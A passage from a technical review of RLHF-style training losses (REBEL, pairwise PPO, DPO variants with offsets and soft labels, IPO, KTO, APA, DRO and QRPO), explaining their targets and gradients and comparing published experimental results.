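| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The second round improved both AlpacaEval scores but lost four points on Arena-Hard, and the third lowered all four scores slightly. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting because every round used the same prompts.

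β was one millionth in the first round, one ten-thousandth in the second and one hundredth in the third, and there was no penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at one millionth, a reward difference of 0.01 sets a target of 10,000 for h, which no realistic amount of training would reach. The factor d − βh therefore stays almost equal to d, and the βh term has no practical effect on overshooting. The first round was in effect an unclipped update weighted by reward differences, limited only by the learning rate and by making a single pass over the data. It shows that such an update can work well on a chat model, but it does not test whether the βh term restrains overshooting. Because β also rose a hundredfold from each round to the next, it is impossible to tell how much of the later decline came from repetition.

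A smaller chat experiment compared REBEL with Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a released model trained from the same starting point with the same reward model and prompts. REBEL scored higher on MT-Bench (8.06 against 7.43) and on length-controlled AlpacaEval (17.3% against 14.7%), but lower on AlpacaEval without length control (12.8% against 14.2%).

Contrastive Policy Gradient is closely related to REBEL. According to Lambert, Cohere used it to train its commercial model Command A. *Command A* (2025) describes a loss on the rewards of two or more responses to a prompt, with no probability-ratio weights, clipping or critic. The responses can come from any source. When the current policy generates them, the method is equivalent to RLOO.

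### Pairwise PPO

The idea of training on reward differences is older than REBEL. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, started from the policy gradient and used the reward of a second response as the baseline for the first. Averaging over both orders gives

∇J = ½ E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x))]

This is RLOO with two responses, and REBEL's first step on a batch points in the same direction. Their algorithm, P3O, differs from REBEL once the policy has changed. To reuse older samples, it multiplies the gradient by the probability ratios of both whole responses. It also keeps a clip. The separate version clips each response's probability ratio, and the joint version clips REBEL's h, the change in log π(y|x) − log π(y′|x) since sampling.

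Suppose P3O's joint clip allows a change of 0.2. Once h passes 0.2 in the rewarded direction, the pair gets no more gradient, whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 3. With β = 1, REBEL would continue to h = 1 if the rewards differ by 1 and to h = 3 if they differ by 3. In P3O, the reward difference scales the gradient but doesn't change the value of h at which the gradient stops.

Wu and colleagues designed P3O partly to remove an inconsistency between reward models and PPO. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. They prove that adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not affect P3O or DPO, but does change PPO's update if the critic starts with the same parameters in both cases and so has not adjusted to the change. A critic that had learned each prompt's typical reward would subtract most of the constant.

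On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. P3O also reached higher rewards than PPO at the same divergence from the supervised model. A comparison with an online version of DPO illustrates how divergence can make answers worse. DPO diverged further from the supervised model than P3O did (12.0 against 9.8). Its answers had the higher reward in 49.5% of comparisons with P3O's, but GPT-4 preferred them in only 45.4%.

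Wu and colleagues also removed the clip from P3O, and training still worked. Their result provides some of the evidence on human preferences that the Countdown experiments could not. The unclipped version reached a slightly higher final reward but moved further from the supervised model for the same reward, especially early in training. The clip helped more at higher learning rates, where each step changes the probabilities more.

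## Preference losses that use how much better one response is

REBEL and P3O take their reward differences from a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model. Its original loss uses only which response won, but several later losses also use the strength of the preference.

### From Bradley–Terry to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substituted the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the best policy into the Bradley–Terry model. The term β log Z(x) cancels, and the probability that a labeller prefers response y_w to response y_l becomes σ(βh), where

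h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

This is the gap that REBEL uses, except that it compares the policy with a fixed reference instead of the policy at the start of a round. DPO then makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising

L = −log σ(βh)

Training is therefore the same as for a Bradley–Terry reward model, with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of a network's score. It needs no critic, clipping or new samples. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

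β σ(−βh) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The product βh is the reward difference that the policy implies, and the weight σ(−βh) is the implied probability that the labeller would prefer the rejected response. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 when βh reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without it.

The loss does not depend on how much better the labeller judged the preferred response to be. Suppose a labeller marks one summary "slightly better" because it reads more smoothly, and marks a summary of another post "much better" because the other summary invents a death. Both pairs start with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and later in training they have the same loss and weight whenever they have the same h.

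Like the Bradley–Terry loss, the DPO loss sets no limit on the gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, one of which people always prefer. The policy that minimizes DPO's loss produces only the preferred response, however large β is. Most datasets have one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous, even if one person in five would have disagreed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because its reward models underfit the labels, which keeps the reward differences finite.

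### Offsets

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number Δ that is larger for clearer preferences:

L = −log σ(βh − Δ)

This is Llama 2's margin loss, applied to the policy instead of a reward model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the offset as a target, with the log-ratio gap h meant to reach at least Δ/β. The loss continues to fall as h grows beyond Δ/β, where its gradient with respect to h is still half its maximum size. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) puts this loss and SimPO into one formula, but SimPO ignores the grade because it uses the same margin for every pair.

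Amini and colleagues usually set the offset Δ to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores. On a seven-point scale, a difference of one point gives an offset of 0, which reduces to plain DPO, while two points give 0.69 and six give 1.79. If the scores differ by less than 1, the offset is negative and the pair has less effect on training than it would under DPO. This happened in their experiment on film reviews, where a classifier's scores for two reviews with the same sentiment always differed by less than 0.5.

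The test most relevant to human feedback used people's seven-point ratings of Reddit summaries. The team trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with and without the offset, and GPT-4 compared the two models' summaries of 100 posts. The offset model won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons at five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. With only 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above half.

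The offset helped more with small datasets and automatic scores. After training on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs scored by a toxicity classifier, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the offset produced almost half as much toxic text, while ordinary DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

### Soft labels and geometric averaging

Soft labels carry over from reward models to the policy in the same way. The probability p that the preferred response is actually better can come from the share of labellers who chose it, from a reward model, or from a fixed conversion of grades. The resulting loss, often called conservative DPO, is

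L = −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

The loss is smallest when σ(βh) = p, so the log-ratio gap h has a finite target of (1/β) ln[p/(1 − p)]. This target is 1.1/β for a "slightly better" label of p = 0.75 and 2.9/β for a "much better" label of p = 0.95.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the same label differently. It replaces the preferred response's probability with the weighted geometric average π(y_w|x)^p π(y_l|x)^(1−p), swaps the weights for the other response, and does the same for the reference. The exponents combine, and DPO's loss becomes

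L = −log σ(β(2p − 1)h)

A label of 0.5 gives no gradient, and a label of 1 gives ordinary DPO. Between these, the label changes how large the pair's gradient is at first, but the gap h still has no finite target. In conservative DPO, by contrast, a pair with p = 0.5 does have a gradient, which moves h back to zero if training on other pairs has changed it.

Soft labels can also come from binary comparisons. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) train a separate preference model on such comparisons and mix its probabilities with the original hard labels. In a controlled test with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, they used a reward model in place of labellers, so the true preference probabilities were known. The preference model estimated these probabilities more accurately than a DPO policy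 trained on the same comparisons. In broader tests, the method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

### A squared loss with a target gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues remove DPO's unlimited gap by changing what the policy maximises. In Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the reward of a response is the probability that people prefer it to one from the behaviour policy. That reward cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force even when preferences are unanimous. For a dataset of comparisons, the loss is

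L = (h − 1/(2β))²

In the example with two responses and a unanimous preference, IPO's best policy gives the preferred response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

The standard loss has the same target for every pair, so, like DPO, it ignores how much better one response is. Repeated votes on a pair can supply this information, because a squared loss is minimised at the average of its targets. If a share p of labellers prefer y_w, their votes give h a target of 1/(2β) and the other votes give it a target of −1/(2β), so the average target is (2p − 1)/(2β). A soft label p can replace the votes. The target is 0.25/β for p = 0.75 and 0.45/β for p = 0.95, which are much closer together than the corresponding targets in conservative DPO.

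*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's finite target can leave a pair in the wrong order. At β = 0.1 the target is 5. If the worse response is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the better one under the reference model, it is still about 20 times as likely under a policy that meets the target exactly. Keeping the policy close to the reference in this way is partly the purpose of a KL penalty. Graded targets at least make wrong orderings less likely for the pairs with the largest difference in quality.

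### Matching the implied gap to a scored gap

If both responses have numerical rewards, training can target the actual difference, d = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a family of losses that measure the distance between βh and ηd, where η sets the scale of the rewards, so the target is h = ηd/β. The paper treats DPO as the case where the target is infinite and IPO as the case where ηd is always 1/2.

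They consider two measures of distance. The first is the squared error ½(βh − ηd)², which is REBEL's regression with a fixed reference, also called distilled DPO when the dataset is fixed. The second converts both gaps into choice probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them, which is the soft-label loss with p = σ(ηd), apart from a constant.

The two versions have the same target but respond differently to errors in large gaps. Suppose the reward model puts one response ahead by 10 and the policy has reached βh = 5. With η = 1, the squared loss pushes with a strength of 5 and the KL loss with a strength of only 0.007. The KL version is therefore less sensitive to a reward model that greatly exaggerates a difference.

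The table compares the losses on one pair labelled "slightly better" and one labelled "much better". The offsets (1 and 3) and soft labels (0.75 and 0.95) are values that Afsharrad and colleagues list for reward models. The reward gaps are 1 and 3, with η = 1. "Push" is the rate at which the loss falls as βh grows, and a negative push narrows the gap. The IPO row uses ½(βh − ½)², which has the same minimum as the loss above.

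| Loss | Target for βh, slightly / much | Push at βh = 0, slightly / much | Push at βh = 2, slightly / much |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Offset | none | 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Soft label | 1.1 / 2.9 | 0.25 / 0.45 | −0.13 / 0.07 |
| Geometric average | none | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| IPO | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.50 | −1.50 / −1.50 |
| Reward-aware, squared | 1 / 3 | 1.00 / 3.00 | −1.00 / 1.00 |
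| Reward-aware, KL | 1 / 3 | 0.23 / 0.45 | −0.15 / 0.07 |

At β = 0.1, a target of 1 for βh means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's becomes about 22,000 times what it was under the reference model. Geometric averaging pushes the pairs with different grades by different amounts at the start, but by βh = 2 it pushes both about equally hard. The offset maintains a difference for longer, while the soft-label and reward-aware losses eventually push the two pairs in opposite directions.

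### Targets and weights in controlled comparisons

The experiments on geometric averaging compare several of these losses on the same data. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and took soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They asked PaLM 2-L which of two responses was better, converted the probabilities of its two possible answers into p, and averaged over both orders of presentation. Most labels for existing datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers built new pairs with more moderate preferences. The binary methods used the same labels, rounded so that the preferred response counted as the outright winner.

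The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each model's output to its own. Plasma Plan is a set of everyday planning tasks, such as going to see a film. "Weighted IPO" multiplies IPO's loss by (2p − 1)² and keeps the same target for every pair.

| Method | Use of the label | Reddit summaries (%) | Helpful dialogue (%) | Harmless dialogue (%) | Plasma Plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 |
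| DPO | binary | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Conservative DPO | target | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Geometric DPO | weight | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 |
| IPO | binary | 20.4 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 56.2 |
| Conservative IPO | target | 19.7 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 55.2 |
| Weighted IPO | weight | 21.9 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 58.7 |

Using the label as a weight worked better than using it as a target in every column. Using it as a target was usually slightly worse than ignoring it, and on Plasma Plan conservative DPO scored seven points lower than ordinary DPO. However, conservative DPO was the best of the three DPO methods at predicting which of two responses PaLM 2-L would prefer.

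The researchers explain this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which an action that is common in the training data has a low reward. Conservative DPO fits the preference probabilities accurately, but its most likely action remains in the low-reward region. The language model tests always took the most likely token, so the same thing could happen there. A policy that overshoots the soft labels moves further from the reference, and a judge that looks only at text quality may reward that. A lower β would also let conservative DPO move further, so part of its deficit may come from the strength of the penalty. PaLM 2-L supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so the table is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

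Sun and colleagues designed a cleaner test of how well each loss optimises a known goal. They treat the scores of one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth. It scores responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 to 120,000 prompts, and later scores the trained model's responses to new prompts. In a first experiment, training on prompts like those in the test gave higher rewards than training on synthetic ones, while scores on the MT-Bench chat benchmark varied too much to separate the two. They also report that the KL version of their loss, with fresh responses at each step, outperformed existing algorithms. Because the test treats the reward model as correct, these results don't show whether the gaps between its scores match human judgement.

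### Losses over several scored responses

A prompt often has more than two graded responses. The KL version extends to K of them by comparing two distributions. Let ℓᵢ be the log-ratio of response i. Then

qᵢ = e^(ηrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηrⱼ),  pᵢ = e^(βℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βℓⱼ),  L = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The normalising constant Z(x) cancels because it multiplies every term in pᵢ equally. The push on response i is qᵢ − pᵢ. The loss is zero when, for every pair of responses, the log-ratios differ by η/β times the difference in rewards.

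For the earlier ratings of 1, 3, 4 and 4, with η = 1, the target shares q are 0.02, 0.15, 0.41 and 0.41. A policy that still equals the reference has p = 0.25 for each response, so the pushes are −0.23, −0.10, +0.16 and +0.16. RLOO gives the three-star response no push, but here its push is negative because the exponential gives the two four-star responses most of the target.

Noise-contrastive alignment, introduced in 2024, has two versions that use explicit rewards, InfoNCA and NCA. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe InfoNCA as comparing several responses through soft labels. NCA sets up a classification task for each response, so the response's own probability matters as well as its position relative to the others.

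*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) compares NCA with two and with four responses per prompt, using Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. Going from two responses to four raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 43.5% to 45.8%. The instruction-following score on IFEval rose from 27.7% to 29.0%, and two science benchmarks improved by less than half a point each. The gains are small but consistent, which suggests that mediocre responses are useful if the loss accounts for their ratings.

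### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO is meant to make preferred responses more likely, but it often makes both responses in a pair less likely. This can happen because DPO's loss, like REBEL's, depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) shows that IPO has the same weakness.

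For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the data contain only a comparison of A and B, which B wins. One trained policy might give them 25%, 41% and 34% of the time, and another 5%, 8% and 87%. Both policies have the same loss because B is about 1.6 times as likely as A in each, even if C is nonsense.

This freedom does not explain why the probabilities fall instead of rising, but Guo and colleagues list several proposed causes. Two responses to a prompt often have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. Pushing down an already unlikely response can also shift probability to the model's most likely output, which may be neither response. They add that after supervised fine-tuning both responses are far more probable than random text, so general forgetting tends to lower them.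 Once the gap is wide, DPO's weight is close to zero and nothing raises the probabilities again.

In the geometric-averaging experiments on Plasma Plan and harmless dialogue, DPO strongly reduced the log-ratios of both responses. Conservative DPO reduced them less, and geometric averaging also slowed the growth of the reward gap.

It is sometimes right for both probabilities to fall. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 2 and 4, the best policy makes the first two responses less likely because the third is so much better. The geometric averaging paper likewise argues that, on open-ended tasks, lowering both responses can leave room for better ones. The danger is that the probability may move to worse responses, because a pairwise loss has no information about which other responses receive it.

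Guo and colleagues looked for signs of this danger by training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. With DPO at β = 0.1, the model's answers grew much longer during training and their win rate fell substantially. Length is indirect evidence, since labellers may also prefer longer answers. But PRO, the group's own method, kept both length and win rate steady on the same comparisons and raised the probabilities of preferred responses.

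PRO rewrites DPO's loss as two terms. One raises or lowers each response's probability according to its score, and the other keeps the policy close to the reference. Ordinary DPO computes the second term only on the labelled responses. PRO adds all unlabelled responses as a single item, whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled ones. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so this item has a probability close to 1 under both the policy and the reference, and its log-ratio is close to zero. The loss therefore compares each labelled response's log-ratio with a value near zero as well as with its rival's, which adds almost no computation.

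Among the graded losses, an offset does not stop the fall in the responses' probabilities and may increase it by requiring a wider gap between them. Soft labels and finite reward targets remove the pressure to widen the gap indefinitely, but still let the probabilities rise or fall together. Scoring more responses per prompt constrains more of their relative probabilities, but not their total. NCA and the version of PRO for numerical scores also constrain the overall level, though this does not make them better on every test. With Mistral-7B, pairwise DPO beat NCA on length-controlled AlpacaEval (18.4% against 17.2%) but scored lower on IFEval (19.2% against 26.4%), while pairwise PRO beat both, with 20.2% and 29.0%.

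### The case for binary labels

Whitfill and Slocum's timings suggest that binary labels take less time to collect, and a developer who collects grades must also choose offsets, probabilities or a reward scale. Binary labels are also unaffected by how widely a labeller spreads their ratings. If one labeller's gaps are twice as wide as another's, both provide the same labels for DPO, but the targets in a squared reward-aware loss are twice as large for the first.

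Binary preference losses are less robust when two responses are nearly equal. DPO, for example, gives a nearly random preference the same weight as a clear one. But a developer can use grades to discard such pairs and then train with a binary loss. Bai's team at Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences.

Binary methods are often competitive. In the PaLM 2 experiments, IPO with binary labels beat geometric DPO with soft labels on summaries and both kinds of dialogue, though it lost by 29 points on planning. In those experiments, the choice between the DPO and IPO families mattered more than whether the loss used the grade. The strongest evidence for using the grade is REBEL's lead over iterative DPO on summaries.

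Guo and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of PRO with and without grades, because both versions trained Mistral-7B on the top-rated answer and one random alternative for each prompt.

| Training data for PRO | ARC (%) | IFEval (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, order only | 61.3 | 29.0 | 43.8 | 32.6 |
| Two answers, GPT-4 ratings | 59.5 | 29.3 | 45.9 | 30.8 |
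| Four answers, GPT-4 ratings | 59.5 | 29.4 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

The first row shows the best result over several values of β, so its scores may be inflated. Adding ratings to the same two answers raised scores on two benchmarks and lowered them on two. Adding two more rated answers raised three scores and left the fourth unchanged.

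## Learning from one scored response at a time

REBEL, DPO and their relatives compare at least two responses to the same prompt. Ordinary users rarely give feedback in that form. They read one answer from a chatbot and click a thumb or leave a star rating. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that records of such feedback are far more plentiful than comparisons, most of which developers pay raters to make. Each record has a prompt x, a response y and a reward r.

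When a language model is the judge, scoring answers separately can be at least as accurate as comparing them. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge pairs of answers for which human preferences were known. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people on 79.3% of summary pairs when it scored each answer separately and on 72.8% when it chose between them. GPT-4's figures were 76.1% and 72.9%.

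REBEL and DPO cancel the normalizer Z(x) by subtracting between two responses to the same prompt, which isn't possible with only one response. The target for the response's log-ratio is (r(x,y) − β log Z(x))/β, so β log Z(x) acts as a threshold for the reward. A training method therefore needs a way to set how good an answer to a given prompt must be before training makes it more likely. A four-star answer may be above the threshold for a hard question and below it for an easy one.

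Errors in the threshold matter because the target log-ratio divides them by β. At β = 0.1, a threshold that is half a point too low makes the target probability of every rated response to that prompt about 150 times too high. The model then learns to imitate mediocre answers. If the threshold is too high, training lowers the probability of good answers along with bad ones, and that probability shifts to responses that nobody has rated.

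### Assuming that Z is 1

Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA) sets Z to 1 and avoids estimating it. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, apply the regression to each token a, given the text so far, s:

L = (log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] − A(s,a)/β)²

A separate value network supplies the advantage A, and the model generates new responses throughout training. Z can be approximated as 1 because advantages measure reward relative to the average, so their mean under the policy is about zero. When A/β is small, e^(A/β) is close to 1 + A/β, so its mean, Z, is close to 1.

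In the earlier example with three responses, setting Z to 1 is a good approximation when β = 10 but not when β = 1. The rewards are 1, 2 and 4 and the reference policy's average reward is 1.9, so the advantages are −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. With β = 10, Z is 1.007 and the correct threshold is only 0.07 above the average reward. With β = 1, Z is 2.17 and the correct threshold is 0.77 above the average. Setting Z to 1 puts the threshold at the average, so with β = 1 the response with a reward of 2 gets a target slightly above its reference probability, although the best policy would halve that probability.

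Zhu and colleagues mostly used β = 0.1, where the approximation is good only if the advantages are well below 0.1. They add that the policy changed very slowly because their learning rate was so low, which makes the exact target less important. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it weakens the claim that the loss trains the policy toward a known target.

One of those experiments used questions from Stack Exchange, where an answer's score rises with the logarithm of its up-votes and gains a point if the questioner accepted it. An answer with seven up-votes scores 3, or 4 if accepted. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached a higher reward with APA than with PPO at a similar divergence from the starting model, and GPT-4 rated the APA-trained model's answers as better. On Anthropic's dialogues, APA reached a higher reward than PPO at three model sizes, though at the largest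 size, 6 billion parameters, PPO controlled the divergence slightly better.

However, APA does not solve the problem of logged ratings. When Zhu and colleagues used APA to train on the dialogue dataset's own responses instead of newly generated ones, performance dropped sharply. They point out that the loss constrains the policy only on choices that appear in the data, and the trained policy soon makes choices outside it.

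Weighted imitation can drop Z with less harm. The trainer fine-tunes the model on its own responses as if they were demonstrations, but gives each one a weight of e^(A/β). Z would only divide the weights of all responses to a prompt by the same number, so leaving it out changes how much the prompt counts but not which policy is best for it. The drawback is that every weight is positive, so training still imitates below-average answers. With β = 1, an answer one point above average gets a weight of 2.7 and an answer one point below gets 0.37.

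Direct Advantage Regression is a version of this with several fresh responses per prompt, a second penalty for moving away from the current policy, and a cap on the weights. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its answers in helpful dialogues beat the reference answers 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for RLOO. On summaries, it won 98.3% of the time and fine-tuning on the best of several sampled answers won 98.1%, so the exact weights seem to have mattered little there.

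### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In experiments with gambles, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

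Let ℓ be the response's log-ratio. The loss is

L = λ_D [1 − σ(β(ℓ − z₀))] for a desirable response

L = λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ℓ))] for an undesirable one

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a trainer make one kind of label count for more, for example when approvals greatly outnumber complaints. The reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

KTO replaces the threshold with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the policy has moved rather than how good the answers to a prompt usually are. Trainers estimate z₀ once per batch, which Richemond and colleagues describe as assuming the same Z for every prompt in the batch. This is less of a problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, because a user who approves an answer has already allowed for how hard the question was. KTO is also robust to errors in z₀, because the label alone decides whether a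 response's probability should rise or fall, and z₀ affects only the size of the change.

That push is proportional to σ(t)[1 − σ(t)], where t = β(ℓ − z₀). It is 0.25 at t = 0, 0.10 at t = 2 or −2, and 0.02 at t = 4 or −4. The small push at extreme values of t protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it also means that a disliked answer that the policy has come to give very often gets almost no correction. DPO's weight, by contrast, is largest for the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly.

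KTO has no finite target, and it labels each response only as good or bad. A trainer who has star ratings must therefore choose a cutoff, and four-star and five-star answers then get the same label. Larger weights for five-star answers would make the initial push toward them stronger but would not set a finite target for the policy.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting each comparison in existing datasets into a desirable and an undesirable response. KTO matched or beat DPO trained on the original pairs in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The ties at the smaller sizes are weak evidence, because the team also found, when comparing earlier methods, that preference training barely improved on supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. KTO still performed about as well as DPO after the team removed up to 90% of the desirable examples, which is a more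 useful result for user feedback. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also describes it as robust to unbalanced labels.

The same team also tried even cruder scores, giving every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, and trained on them with an offline version of PPO. This method performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama, but it was sensitive to its settings.

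### Learning the threshold with a second network

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) uses the numerical rating and trains a value network V(x) to predict the threshold for each prompt. Richemond and colleagues minimise

L(π, V) = ½ E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²]

where the average runs over a fixed dataset of rated responses. Call the expression inside the square the residual, e. With θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the value network's, the gradients are

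∇_φ L = −E[e ∇V(x)]

∇_θ L = −β E[e ∇log π(y|x)]

A response that scores better than expected thus raises both its own probability and the threshold for its prompt. Writing out the residual splits the policy's gradient into two parts:

∇_θ L = −β E[(r − V) ∇log π − (β/2) ∇(log[π/π_ref])²]

The first part is a policy gradient with V as the baseline. The second is a penalty that pulls the log-ratio back to zero. This penalty replaces the KL penalty, and the two penalties have the same gradient only when the responses come from the current policy.

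The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, each with one response and its rating.
2. Compute the residual e for each response.
3. Move the policy's parameters in the direction of the average of e ∇log π(y|x).
4. Move the value network's parameters in the direction of the average of e ∇V(x).

Step 3 leaves out the factor β. Richemond and colleagues found that this works better, probably because the policy would otherwise learn at a very different rate from the value network.

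Suppose β = 1, a response has a rating of 2, V predicts 0.5 and the policy still equals the reference. The residual is 1.5, so training raises both V and the response's probability. If V later reaches 1.2 and the log-ratio reaches 0.8, the residual is zero and the response no longer changes either one. If the log-ratio instead rises to 1.5 with V at 1.2, the residual is −0.7 and training lowers the probability again.

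V also changes as the policy improves. For a fixed policy, the best V is the average of r − β log[π/π_ref] over the data. In the three-response example, with β = 1 and data from the reference policy, V first approaches the average reward, 1.9, and reaches the correct threshold, 2.67, only as the policy approaches the best one. APA would keep V at the average reward. Because the responses are off-policy, a wrong V biases the policy's update.

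The policy and the threshold have a unique correct solution if the data cover every response the reference can give. Real data cover far fewer, and one rating per prompt is the hardest case. A single rating gives one equation for two unknowns, the threshold and the log-ratio. A value network that memorised the rating of every prompt would bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO can learn from such data only if the value network generalises, so that it predicts the usual rating of answers to similar prompts.

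### DRO against KTO on UltraFeedback

Richemond and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, an older Google model, on UltraFeedback. They rescaled GPT-4's ratings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For KTO, they counted a response as desirable if its rating was above the batch average. Google's PaLM 2 judged the results on 5,000 test prompts.

| Comparison | 770M parameters, wins (%) | 3B parameters, wins (%) |
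|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4 | 57.5 |

The team tried three values of β for KTO and used the best, 5. It ran DRO at β = 1, which later turned out to be the best of the same three values for DRO. DRO's leads over KTO are many times larger than the variation between groups of test prompts, which was about one point.

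These results do not show how much of DRO's lead over KTO comes from the learned threshold, because DRO also received the full ratings while KTO received only binary labels. Those labels were probably worse than a user's would be, because they were set within batches that mixed prompts. An ordinary answer to an easy question could be labeled desirable, and the best available answer to a hard question could be labeled undesirable.

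The team tested the threshold more directly in an ablation on the smaller model. They varied whether V had its own network or shared the policy's, and whether it gave separate values or one value for the whole batch. The table shows win rates against the starting model after 10,000 training steps.

| | One value per batch (%) | Separate values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| Separate networks | 72.1 | 76.6 |

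With separate networks, letting the threshold vary added 4.5 points, and the resulting model won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the model trained with a constant threshold. Holding the threshold constant, as KTO does, was therefore a modest handicap. Sharing a network was much worse, lowering scores by 14 to 21 points. A developer who wants DRO's benefits therefore has to store and train a second model, which is one of the burdens critic-free methods were meant to remove.

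The win rate was not very sensitive to tuning. It stayed between 73.7% and 78.9% as both learning rates varied over a fiftyfold range, and reducing β from 1 to 0.1 lowered it to 70.5%.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and Richemond and colleagues say that tests on more tasks and larger models are still necessary. DRO's lead over KTO was 13 points above an even split with the smaller model and 7.5 with the larger one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Although DRO uses UltraFeedback's responses one at a time, its value network was trained on several ratings for many prompts, an advantage most user logs would not provide.

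### Replacing the score with a rank

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, change the reward so that nobody has to estimate Z. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces a response's score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

q(x,y) = the share of reference responses that score no higher than y

If a response scores at least as well as 80% of the reference responses, q is 0.8.

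This helps because Z, the average of e^(reward/β) over the reference's responses, depends only on how their rewards are distributed. Raw scores can have any distribution, but ranks have a known one. By definition, 30% of reference responses fall in the bottom 30%, 50% in the bottom half, and so on, so without ties the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average over an even spread is an integral:

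Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The same Z holds for every prompt, and the loss has no unknown term:

L = (q(x,y) − β log Z − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²

Estimating Z from raw scores would be hopeless in some cases. Suppose a reward model's scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1. Most of Z then comes from responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in 10²³ is that good. For large n, the error in β log Z from n samples has a standard deviation of about

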